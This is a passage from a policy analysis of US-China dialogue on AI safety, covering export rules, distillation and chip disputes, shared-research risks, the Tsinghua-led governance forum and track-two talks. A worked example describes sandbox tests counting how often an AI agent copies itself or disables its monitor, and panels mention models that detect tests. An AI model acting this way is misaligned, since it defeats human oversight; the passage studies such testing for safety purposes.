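Some invitees will be unable to attend. Staff of Chinese public institutions generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for work, and visitors in either direction need visas. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet, and that they should be able to talk without worrying that attending will make later travel or academic exchanges harder. She proposes meeting online or in third countries. Guest and colleagues had suggested Singapore and Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both governments.

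The next step is legal review. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the usual checks for academics who work with colleagues in a rival country. They may have to look up the person and the institution on sanctions lists, ask about military links, and consult the US Commerce Control List, which sets out items subject to export controls, such as encryption software. Under American rules, explaining controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in the United States. Published information is generally exempt, which is a strong reason to build a technical agenda around published papers.

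Bucknall and colleagues object that few of these procedures deal with the technology itself. A sanctions check can identify a university that is off limits, but not whether a conversation about testing an AI model would help a rival build a better one. The rules can also discourage harmless work, and the Biden administration created exemptions to let American companies work with Chinese ones on technical standards.

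Attending can also damage a participant's career. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders may accuse participants of improper contact with an adversary, and that officials may see a dialogue as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. They recommend non-partisan funding partly because people on either side may stay away from a meeting that seems to favour one country.

### Distillation and chips

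Two disputes in 2026 made it harder to bring the companies together. One was over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

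The argument had started before the accusations. Xiao's essay, published five days earlier, describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Bessent then raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards. In China, a government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

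The two sides disagree about whether anyone did anything wrong. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An unnamed American official called it the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors.

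Choosing participants is difficult for convenors because the companies that the US government accuses of copying American models also employ the engineers most worth inviting. Alibaba's research institute already takes part in track-two talks. American laboratories now have to consider whether their staff should talk to employees of an accused company about how models behave.

The other dispute is about chips. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the American law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had been using such data centres abroad to access chips they could not import. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access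 entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The rule took effect on the second day of a summit in Shenzhen where Bessent had expected Trump and Xi to advance the new AI dialogue. Xiao had asked governments to avoid similar timing. After the rule, Chinese participants may well suspect that an American proposal for more safety testing is another way to slow China down, and Americans may suspect that a Chinese request for technical exchange is another way to obtain technology.

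A dialogue about safety testing probably works better if chips are left to a separate meeting, because the 2024 Geneva talks went badly when one delegation wanted to discuss safety and the other export controls. Experts can still discuss chips in private, as they did at the Beijing talks that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations helped convene in October 2025.

### Topics that both countries already write about

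One way to find an agenda is to look for subjects on which both countries have already taken a position. In April 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Bilingual researchers read them line by line and marked every passage about a risk from AI or a way of governing it, which produced 241 Chinese and 189 American quotations. Two researchers then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion.

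A grade of "strong" meant that nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" meant some agreement but also important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and the public |
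| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; models that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The American and Chinese documents differed widely on some of the topics graded moderate. On chemical and biological weapons, the American documents focused on how much an AI model would help an attacker beyond what was already available on the internet. The Chinese benchmark listed hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A Chinese standards committee mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons in one draft of a safety standard but removed the mention from a later draft. Two experts could therefore agree that models need testing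 for chemical risks while having different tests in mind.

The Chinese documents contained some concern about models that copy themselves or escape human oversight, but it was much more common in the American ones. Wasil and Durgin's looser survey of public statements, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), found more agreement. They quote a Chinese standard under which providers should watch for models able to deceive people or replicate themselves, and warnings from Chinese scientists about runaway AI. They looked specifically for statements acknowledging extreme risks, so their collection shows that such concern exists in both countries but is weak evidence of how common it is.

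Siddiqui and colleagues match topics to different kinds of dialogue. They would leave it to governments to discuss national security testing and how to keep models away from terrorists and criminals. Standards bodies could discuss the reliability of commercial products, and an existing industry coalition on labelling AI-generated content could bring in Chinese companies. For track two, they suggest newer ideas, such as registering powerful models, applying extra rules above a set threshold of computing power, and using AI systems to test other AI systems.

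The study is a good source of opening topics, but it acknowledges that common ground does not show where dialogue would be most valuable. If both countries already agree that AI should be reliable, experts may gain little from meeting to discuss it. The American half of the study is also dated, since 161 of its 189 quotations came from the executive branch, many of them from the order that Trump rescinded.

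### What rivals can share safely

A topic that both sides agree on may still be unsafe to discuss in detail. Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways joint work on AI safety could harm a participating country. It could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It could help a rival catch up or pull ahead. It could expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could let a hostile partner do damage, perhaps by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

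They applied these criteria to four areas of research, two of which seemed easier for rivals to cooperate on. The first, verification, means finding ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Checking a known fact teaches a rival little about how to build the system, though inspectors in a data centre might also see things they were not sent to check. The second, writing shared protocols, mostly involves putting existing knowledge into an agreed form. The main danger is political, because governments and companies have used standards bodies to promote their own interests.

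Cooperation on shared infrastructure and evaluations looked harder. A computing cluster for safety research can also train more capable models, and an evaluation may depend on techniques or information that one side wants to keep to itself. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid either area.

Their approach has some historical support. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the rest of the system. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both safer and more useful to customers.

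The paper assesses risks and leaves the benefits for later work, so its ranking shows which areas are least dangerous, but a convenor still has to decide which are worth pursuing. It also doesn't provide independent support for the study on promising topics, because Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum is a lead author of both.

Guest and Williams had considered the problem a year earlier from the point of view of national security officials. They distinguish spreading knowledge of how to build a dangerous system from revealing how good one's own systems are. Revealing capabilities can be harmful even if no method leaks, because a rival who learns where a country is weak can attack it there. It is less clear whether such disclosure also speeds up a race to build AI. They cite one mathematical model in which more information makes the race more dangerous, and a newer one in which this happens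 only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

### An example: testing for loss of control

An American laboratory and a Chinese university might want to compare tests for loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In one test, the researchers put an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed computer environment, and give it an ordinary task. They leave it a way to copy itself to another machine or switch off the program that monitors it, and count how often it tries to do either.

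By Bucknall and colleagues' criteria, the exchange would do little to make AI more capable everywhere, because the test measures a model without improving it. Developers sometimes train models to do well on a published test, but here that would mean training them to leave the monitor alone. A test of whether a model *can* copy itself is riskier than a test of whether it tries, because anyone who wants a self-copying model could use the score as a guide.

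The exchange could still help one side more than the other. Testers use elicitation techniques, prompts and tools that get the best possible performance out of a model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A laboratory with better techniques would give away something valuable by sharing them. The two sides could instead share only the scenario and the scoring rule and let each team write its own prompts, but the results would then be harder to compare.

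Secrets are a smaller problem here than in a test of hacking or weapons knowledge, which may require details of real networks or pathogens. But a result from an unreleased model would reveal how advanced it was, and a realistic sandbox might resemble the laboratory's own security system. Using an invented network and a publicly available model would avoid both problems, though suitable models may become scarcer. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China can step back from the battle* reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. Each government fears that the other would use its best models to attack it.

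If the two teams write the test software together, one could sabotage it by hiding a flaw that lets its own models pass or opens the other team's computers to intruders. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, and the same precautions would work here. If each team ran the test on its own machines, neither would need access to the other's systems.

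The two sides could therefore exchange test designs, scoring rules, published software and results on public models, but withhold their elicitation techniques and anything about unreleased models. Guest and Williams reach a similar conclusion and list technical details of tests for evading oversight among the lower-risk topics. The arrangement leaves a large gap, because a developer's most dangerous model may be unreleased, and neither side would learn whether the other had tested it.

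### How much to attempt at first

At an online event on 6 October 2026, announced in Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026), three American specialists discussed how much AI dialogue should attempt. They were mainly talking about official dialogue, but unofficial convenors face the same choice. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, quotes all three.

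Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two countries would exchange limited information about worrying incidents, including ones already in the news, and add more over time. They could start right away because they wouldn't first have to negotiate what each side must disclose. But each side could choose the incidents that embarrass it least, so a long exchange of already published information could look like progress.

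Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges without binding promises of mutual restraint. He mentioned tests for loss of control, sandboxes that actually contain a model, and the problem of models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Sheehan (2026) had earlier called this approach "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, arguing that, for now, it matters far more that both countries get better at safety than that they agree to do the same things. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* adopts his idea and concludes that such a dialogue is not a negotiation.

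The parallel approach suits track two because it does not require participants to commit their governments, which they cannot do. Cheating is also less of a worry, since neither side gives anything up in return for a promise. The approach works best for precautions that a laboratory would want anyway. If a precaution means releasing a model six months late, the laboratory may want assurance that its Chinese or American competitor is waiting too, which an exchange of good practice cannot provide.

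James Andrew Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, said arms control was not a suitable framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic. The differences over chemical risks in the 2024 documents support his first reason. The lack of data is an argument for track-two work on verification, which could supply some of the missing methods before governments want to negotiate.

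Chan also stressed the importance of official support. He said that people in China take a "green light from the top" as permission to engage with the subject. This matters for unofficial dialogue too, because many Chinese participants work for the state.

Xiao's proposals are broader than any of these. She borrows three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment. She sees the first, misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. The two governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled cyberattacks, draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities, and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content work together. For the second, malfunctions of frontier models, she wants a technical working group that meets regularly to compare evaluation methods,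 testing before release and incident reports. She thinks the third, systemic risks, which include effects on children, jobs and education, may be the least politically sensitive.

She believes the obstacles are more political than technical, because experts already discuss many of these subjects in track-two meetings. This is only partly true of misuse. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* also suggests biosecurity as an early topic, since neither country wants a terrorist group to use AI to make a biological weapon. But Bucknall and colleagues count tests of a model's biological knowledge among the areas most likely to involve national security secrets. A dialogue on this subject can compare how each country decides who may use a powerful model, without discussing the questions used to test it.

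## Holding a public forum: the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum

Some convenors hold their discussions in public, so participants share only what they are willing to see reported. Tsinghua University started the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum, an annual conference, in December 2020 and now runs it with universities in Hong Kong and Singapore. The University of Melbourne joined them in 2025. The forum usually lasts a day or two. Participants give speeches and sit on panels but do not negotiate or sign anything. The seventh forum took place in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026.

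### The forum since 2020

The main organiser is Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), whose dean, Xue Lan, also advises the Chinese government. The UN Development Programme (UNDP) supported the first forum. UNDP (2020) called it the first of its kind in China and hoped it would lead a worldwide conversation about governing AI. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, proposed an inclusive international committee to govern AI. Other speakers included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. One panel agreed that some form of AI governance was needed and inevitable, a view most people at such a conference would already hold.

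I-AIIG's *About Previous Forums* (2024) describes the first four forums. The later entries in this table come from the host universities and the Chinese press.

| Year and place | Hosts | Theme | Reported attendance | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, Tsinghua | Tsinghua, with UNDP | International AI Cooperation and Governance in the Post-COVID World | 70 guests; over 200 people online | White paper, released during the G20 summit in 2021 |
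| 2021, Tsinghua | Tsinghua, with UNDP | To Build a Balanced and Inclusive AI Governance System | Over 70 experts from 20 countries; over 500 participants | None listed |
| 2022, Tsinghua | Tsinghua, with UN agencies | AI Governance and International Cooperation for a Resilient Future | Over 100 experts from more than 20 countries | None listed |
| 2023, Hong Kong | Tsinghua; Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) | Developing a Global Framework for AI Governance | Over 50 experts, executives and officials | Draft report on safety practices for frontier AI |
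| 2024, Singapore | National University of Singapore (NUS); Tsinghua; HKUST | International Cooperation on AI Governance | 53 panellists announced | Outcome report |
| 2025, Melbourne | University of Melbourne; Tsinghua; NUS; HKUST | Inclusive AI: Who Builds, Who Benefits? | Nearly 100 experts | Outcome report |
| 2026, Hong Kong | HKUST; Tsinghua; NUS | Creating a trustworthy, safe and inclusive AI future together | No figure | Several research reports |

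I-AIIG mentions no publications for 2021 or 2022, but it does count press coverage and livestream views. It reports three million views in 2021 and more than seven million in 2022. The forum therefore had publicity, although some of these views may have lasted only a few seconds.

The organisers' aims have stayed broad, and none came with a measure of success that could be checked a year later. In 2023 they wanted to discuss strategies for a comprehensive global framework to govern generative AI. In 2024 they wanted international cooperation to complement national rules and companies' self-regulation. I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2025) reports that in Melbourne, Jeannie Paterson, whose AI ethics centre hosted the forum, said the goal was to "move beyond narratives of competition toward a model of shared responsibility".

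The 2026 forum at HKUST had two high-level dialogues and four thematic sessions, according to Legal Daily's *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026). They covered global governance, law, education and children's welfare. Xinhua reports that the organisers released several pieces of research at the forum.

Hong Kong's justice secretary, Paul Lam, gave the most specific policy news. Eastmoney's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规 已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026) reports that he told the forum a government working group had made a first review of more than 600 existing laws and that the government was considering new legislation on AI. He also announced a team to study who is liable when an AI product causes an accident. The review had begun in March, before the forum, so Lam was publicizing a policy already under way.

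### Leaving mainland China

The forum moved from mainland China to Hong Kong in 2023. Concordia AI thought the organisers were using Hong Kong's position as a bridge between China and the rest of the world. It also called the forum "arguably the most significant governance-focused AI conference in China", though it had an interest in the event, having run a session on frontier AI there. Keynote speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The EU, Brazil, South Africa and Malaysia sent officials.

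Concordia AI's session had thirteen guests. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic explained his company's policy of tightening security as its models become more dangerous. He then joined a panel with xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba and Tsinghua professor Zhou Bowen, who predicted that developers would eventually spend more computing power on aligning models than on training them. The panel strongly agreed that testing frontier models was important but thought existing methods were limited. In a second panel, Chen Qi of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy said that governments should talk less about competition and export controls and more about common interests.

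Even in Beijing, a forum in December 2023 would have attracted more foreign guests than the 2022 forum, which opened nine days after ChatGPT's release, when mainland China still required foreign visitors to quarantine. Holding the 2023 forum in Hong Kong probably made it easier for some of them to come, but there is no way to tell how many.

Each host university invited its own colleagues and local officials, and the subjects changed with the speakers. In 2024, speakers came from Singapore's media and technology regulator, its AI safety institute and its foundation for testing AI. The 2025 forum in Melbourne included a public talk on AI and Indigenous languages and a panel on whether a university education would keep its value, according to I-AIIG's *Agenda of the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025* (2026). All four panellists on technical approaches to responsible AI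 were academics from the University of Melbourne. The only speaker from an American university was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

Meeting outside mainland China may have encouraged some frankness. In Singapore, HKUST's provost, Guo Yike, described how Hong Kong had built its first large language model. The developers struggled to buy the machines because the city was on an embargo list. They then had to choose whose values to give the model. Following the principles behind GPT risked conflict with national policy, but Beijing's standards might not suit a city that is supposed to have its own system. A mainland host might have been less comfortable with such an unusually direct account of the political problem in a technical project.

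Moving the forum did not make the mainland participants more independent of the state. Yang Bin, then a vice-president of Tsinghua, used much of his opening speech in Singapore to present Chinese government initiatives and Beijing's view that the United Nations should coordinate AI governance. The forum may also have lost some of its audience at home by moving, since I-AIIG gives no livestream figures for Hong Kong in 2023 or for Melbourne.

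When the forum returned to Hong Kong in 2026, the local speakers promoted the city. Harry Shum, who chairs HKUST's council, called Hong Kong an ideal platform for building a global consensus on AI governance, and Lam argued much the same. These remarks again reflected the host's desire for status, and they took up speaking time.

### Who spoke in Singapore

The 2024 forum has the fullest public record. Koh, Norhashim and colleagues summarise its two days of talks at NUS in *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*. They state that there were nine panels and 53 panellists, but they list ten panels with 44 places for panellists, plus a moderator for each panel. They name 57 different people in all, including the opening and keynote speakers.

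| Where the speaker's institution is based | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Mainland China | 14 |
| Singapore | 14 |
| United States | 8 |
| United Nations bodies | 5 |
| Hong Kong | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 3 |
| European Union | 3 |
| Australia, India, South Korea and Switzerland | 1 each |
| Hard to place (a consultancy and an investment firm) | 2 |

The table counts company staff by their employer's headquarters, which makes the American presence look larger than it was. Five of the eight people counted as American worked for American companies, several in jobs covering Asia. Two were academics: Martin Hellman of Stanford, a founder of modern cryptography, and Li Bo, who studies AI safety at two universities in Illinois. The eighth had run the standards arm of the IEEE, an engineers' association. None of the eight came from the US government, an American think tank, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

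Universities and research institutes supplied 29 of the 57 speakers, and companies supplied 12. Seven came from governments or public bodies that work on AI, four of them in Singapore and none in mainland China. The other nine came from the UN, non-profits and standards organisations.

The forum therefore brought together Chinese and Singaporean academics more than Chinese and Americans. A panel on international cooperation called for more engagement between the United States and China, with speakers from Zhipu AI, Tencent and another Chinese company but none from an American laboratory or university. American officials could have learned something about Chinese experts' views in Singapore, but Chinese officials seeking American views would have done better at one of the closed dialogues.

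### The safety panel

The panel on AI safety included people who could act on what they heard. Lam Kwok Yan directed Singapore's AI safety institute, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer of the British one. Tang Jie was a professor at Tsinghua and chief scientist of the developer Zhipu AI. Xue Lan could take ideas to the Chinese government. Friederike Grosse-Holz of the EU's AI Office took part by video, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI moderated. If the panel had met in private, it would have been a track 1.5 meeting, although neither the Chinese nor the US government had sent a serving official.

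The panel's members thought that safety standards had to keep up with autonomous agents and with models that handle images and sound as well as text. They saw no consensus on how much to invest in safety. They worried about models that flatter their users or detect when they are being tested, and discussed global red lines, which also appear in scientists' joint statements. Climate policy offered a partial model, since it involves many countries and helps poorer ones to pay, but the panel thought AI needed faster mechanisms. It also discussed self-driving cars, hospitals and attacks that get round a model's safeguards.

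Koh and colleagues summarize all this by theme and don't attribute points to individual speakers, so readers can't tell whether Leung proposed red lines and Tang agreed, or whether Tang mentioned them at all. It would be useful to know whether Zhipu's chief scientist endorsed a specific limit in front of a British official. Although the panel was public, the summary is hardly better than notes taken under the Chatham House Rule as a record of what each side accepted.

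### Three expectations for 2025

Unlike most conference panels, this one made predictions that outsiders can check. It expected progress in 2025 towards a universally accepted definition of AI safety, a collaborative global safety project, and systematic approaches to chemical, biological and cyber risks. But Koh and colleagues name no one responsible for any of these.

No definition of safety followed. After the Melbourne forum in November 2025, I-AIIG wrote that discussions would continue on the foundations for "an internationally trusted AI safety baseline". The term itself had also become less settled, as Leung's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for common safety standards in July 2026. The definition may have been the least important of the three, since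 countries can agree on a test without defining safety, but it was also the one that a group of experts could most easily have drafted themselves.

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, is the closest thing to a global project. Xu (2026), in *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, describes a Washington seminar on the report's second edition. But the Singapore panel had already cited the report as an existing initiative, so the second edition cannot be the new project the panel had in mind. The UN's scientific panel on AI released a preliminary report in July 2026, but that report also reviews evidence. A joint project would presumably have researchers from several countries developing or testing safety methods together.

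Xue said in July 2026 that scientists needed "safe zones" where they could work together on AI safety despite political tensions. He also wanted closer cooperation between national AI safety institutions. These requests suggest that the project his panel had expected was not running.

The third expectation is harder to judge, because a "systematic approach" could be that of one company, one country or the whole world. Anthropic already had a systematic policy when Sellitto presented it in Hong Kong in 2023. There is little evidence of an international approach. Chinese and American documents differed over chemical and biological risks in 2024, and Xiao Qian, a vice-dean of I-AIIG, wanted lists of unacceptable cyber activities that were still only a proposal in September 2026. I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes a framework, launched by a Tsinghua dean in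 July 2026, for classifying the risks of AI agents and assessing their capabilities. The framework is a start, but it comes from a single university and covers only one new kind of risk.

By the panel's own deadline, neither the definition, the global project nor a shared approach to chemical, biological and cyber risks had appeared. The discussion may still have been useful, because Leung or Tang may have changed a test after hearing the other, and outsiders would never know. But a year was a very short time for these goals, and a panel that had planned to pursue them would have chosen smaller ones.

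The Melbourne forum was an opportunity to follow up on the three expectations, but I-AIIG's account of it does not mention them, and nobody from the 2024 safety panel sat on the new one. The new panel's members were a learning-technology manager from an Australian university, a public policy scholar from Tsinghua, a corporate affairs director at Microsoft and an engineering lecturer from the Australian National University. An ethics manager from Globethics, a Geneva non-profit, moderated. The panelists may have had useful things to say about risks in their own fields, but none ran a safety institute or built frontier models.

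The organisers had announced that the session would produce a shared map of the most important safety risks, with proposed actions. Globethics' *Global experts map path forward for AI safety in Melbourne* (2025) reports that the speakers "contributed to developing" such a map, which leaves open whether they finished it. A map of risks would also come at an earlier stage than the approaches to specific risks that the Singapore panel had expected by then.

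Russell made the most concrete safety proposals in Melbourne. He suggested regulating AI systems as products, supervising high-risk systems as governments supervise medicines and nuclear power, or redesigning AI so that developers can verify what it will do. He warned that deploying systems nobody fully understands could cause an accident on the scale of Chernobyl. The forum had no procedure for choosing among his proposals.

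### Narrow and shallow

Simon Chesterman, the vice-provost of NUS who opened the Singapore forum, complained that discussions of AI governance tend to be narrow and shallow. He said they concentrate on the United States, Europe and China, and that speakers stay with general principles and avoid practical detail. As one of the hosts, he said this forum would include more people, particularly from Asia, and take a more practical approach.

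The Singapore forum broadened participation mainly among Asian institutions. It had as many speakers from Singapore as from mainland China, and panels discussed language models for Southeast Asia and public services in India and South Korea. No speaker worked for an institution in Africa or Latin America, although several UN staff spoke about the needs of poorer countries. A speaker from the Indian Institute of Public Administration appeared only by video. The Melbourne forum's theme was who builds AI and who benefits, but I-AIIG names experts from only six countries there: China, Australia, Singapore, the United States, Britain and New Zealand.

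The forum did less to prevent shallow discussion, though some panels became quite technical. The panel on testing explained why fixed benchmarks stop working once their questions enter the training data of new models, and recommended multi-agent simulations. The panel on safety in deployed products suggested using insurance prices to reward safer systems. Others concluded that governments should balance innovation with regulation or that law needs values. A panel on public services recommended "digital fasting" and more places to meet in person. With ten panels in two days, few speakers can have had time to work through a proposal and its problems.

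In his keynote in Singapore, Xue described international AI governance as a "regime complex", a patchwork of overlapping institutions, and said it had too little accountability, unequal access to technology and weak tools. He proposed a global network for exchanging knowledge and a fund for AI education and infrastructure in developing countries. A government could act on the fund proposal, but a conference speech leaves out the points on which countries disagree, namely who would pay for the fund, who would run it and which existing programme it would replace.

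### What a public forum is good for

The public format's best result may be the contacts people make. Paterson was a panellist in Singapore in 2024 and a host in Melbourne a year later, so the organisers found at least one new partner institution through the forum or alongside it. Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's technology regulator spoke in Hong Kong in 2023 and in Singapore in 2024, and Tse moderated the safety discussion at both. Russell, the visitor from Berkeley, now sits on I-AIIG's academic committee. People who meet every December can contact each other during the rest of the year, and newcomers can easily meet them at a public conference. CAIDE's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum*, a booking page from Paterson's centre, lists free tickets for individual sessions in Melbourne.

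Holding the forum in public also has some value, because a Chinese academician can make a danger from frontier AI a more respectable subject for others by raising it in front of Chinese journalists. Zhang Bo, a founding figure of AI research in China, did something like this in Hong Kong in 2023 when he said that large models behaved in unexpected ways and that governance had to prevent misuse. His remarks could reach students and engineers, who would not have seen a confidential memo to a ministry.

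But an audience makes other work impossible. Officials can't test an offer they may later want to disown, and a laboratory is unlikely to describe an unannounced failure. Speakers from rival countries also have an incentive to agree in general terms, since a public quarrel would embarrass the host.

The organisers could improve follow-up without making the forum secret or asking anyone to sign a text. Because the forum is annual, they could open each year's safety session with the previous year's expectations and ask a named person to report on progress. I-AIIG already posts outcome reports, and its *Outcome Report* (2026) for Melbourne appeared in February, about three months after the event. That left about nine months to pursue the report's conclusions before the next forum.

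### State-run conferences

China's government runs larger conferences on the same subjects, and these carry more political weight than the university forum. President Xi gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, and the audience included the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand. Representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations attended, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*. The conference produced that statement, which the chair can issue without every delegation signing it.

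On the eve of the conference, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Lingua Sinica's *AI Regional Forum* notes that no major Western economy joined, and that the agreement's phrase "people-centered approach" comes from Xi's 2023 initiative. The agreement is a far more concrete result than any from the university forum, but most of the governments that signed it had no dispute with Beijing over AI, so it does little for dialogue between China and the West.

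I-AIIG has held its own forum at the Shanghai conference for four consecutive years. The 2026 event drew more than 300 people and, by I-AIIG's count, over 150,000 online views. Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries, and the head of UNDP gave a speech. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate and philanthropist, and Paul Triolo, an American consultant on Chinese technology, joined a discussion of how international bodies could work together. A second discussion asked how China could contribute to global AI governance, and all its panellists came from Chinese universities and companies. The event had more guests and launches than the December forum, but its agenda was closer to the host government's.

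The World Internet Conference is closer to China's security agencies. It held its AI security forum in Hong Kong on 14 April 2026, and the guests included the chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (China Daily, 2026). China's national computer emergency response centre was one of the organisers, and Chinese technology companies supported the event. The forum was due to discuss China's AI safety governance framework and the risks of AI agents (World Internet Conference, 2026). A foreign expert who wanted to question Chinese regulators would have found more of them there than at HKUST eight months later. Both meetings took place in Hong Kong, so their differences came from the convenors and guests, and holding a forum outside Beijing doesn't by itself make it less official.

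### Side events at the United Nations

The same Tsinghua institute has also begun to hold events around UN meetings, where it does not have to choose between a Chinese and a Western venue. On 6 July 2026 it hosted one in Geneva with the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit that works on how international bodies handle risks from technology. Nearly 200 people attended the event, an official side event of the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

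The choice of setting made sense that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes about six weeks in which the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met the heads of AI companies in France, and the UN brought together all its member states in Geneva. The Shanghai conference followed. Western governments dominated the G7 meeting and China dominated the Shanghai conference, but both sides could attend the UN meeting without appearing to join the other's camp.

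Chesterman's complaint about narrowness also applied less to the side event than to the December forum. The speakers included Kenya's technology envoy; Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel; and a co-chair of a network on trustworthy AI in developing countries. China's deputy representative to the UN in Geneva took part, but I-AIIG does not list an American official among the main speakers.

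Xue objected to the exclusion of researchers because of their nationality, which he said went against the values of science. Some of his audience worked for governments that could change the rules on visas and research partnerships, so his objection was more likely to reach people who could act on it than it would have been in Melbourne. Russell argued for a "safe envelope" of internationally agreed limits on how AI systems behave. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report was there to say what the science could support.

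I-AIIG reports that a further session on governing frontier AI took place in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly. Side events don't bind anyone either, and the diplomats who attend them hear many other proposals in the same week. Their advantage is timing, because the UN will hold its next Global Dialogue in 2027 and a proposal from Geneva can be directed at that official meeting. There was never such a meeting for the three expectations from Singapore.

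## Holding closed talks between policy experts

American and Chinese experts met three times between October 2019 and December 2020 to discuss military uses of AI, and agreed to keep their findings confidential. The talks stayed private until a session at Tsinghua's first public forum, in December 2020, presented the results. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which hosted the talks, have continued them since. Li's essay gives a total of twelve rounds, but CISS has also announced a thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, and a fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026.

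### How the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began

In July 2019, another Tsinghua conference, the World Peace Forum, included a session on AI governance. Afterwards, people from Brookings asked Fu Ying, who chaired CISS, about starting a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian gave this account in January 2025 at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), where members of both teams described how their talks worked.

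Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, said people in Washington and Beijing were already talking about an AI arms race. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, had beaten the best human players at the board game Go, which made military applications seem closer. Meserole feared that each country would build up its military AI because it could not tell what the other intended. He also thought the rules on nuclear weapons had begun between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries. He hoped rules for AI might do the same.

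The Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, Andrew Forrest's charity, paid for the talks. After the first round in Beijing, the teams met in third countries or online.

### From invitation to report

Each host chooses its own team. Tsinghua CISS's interim report, *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists 17 Chinese members, including two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law and a professor who studies how people work with computers. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side in the early rounds. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, later took over.

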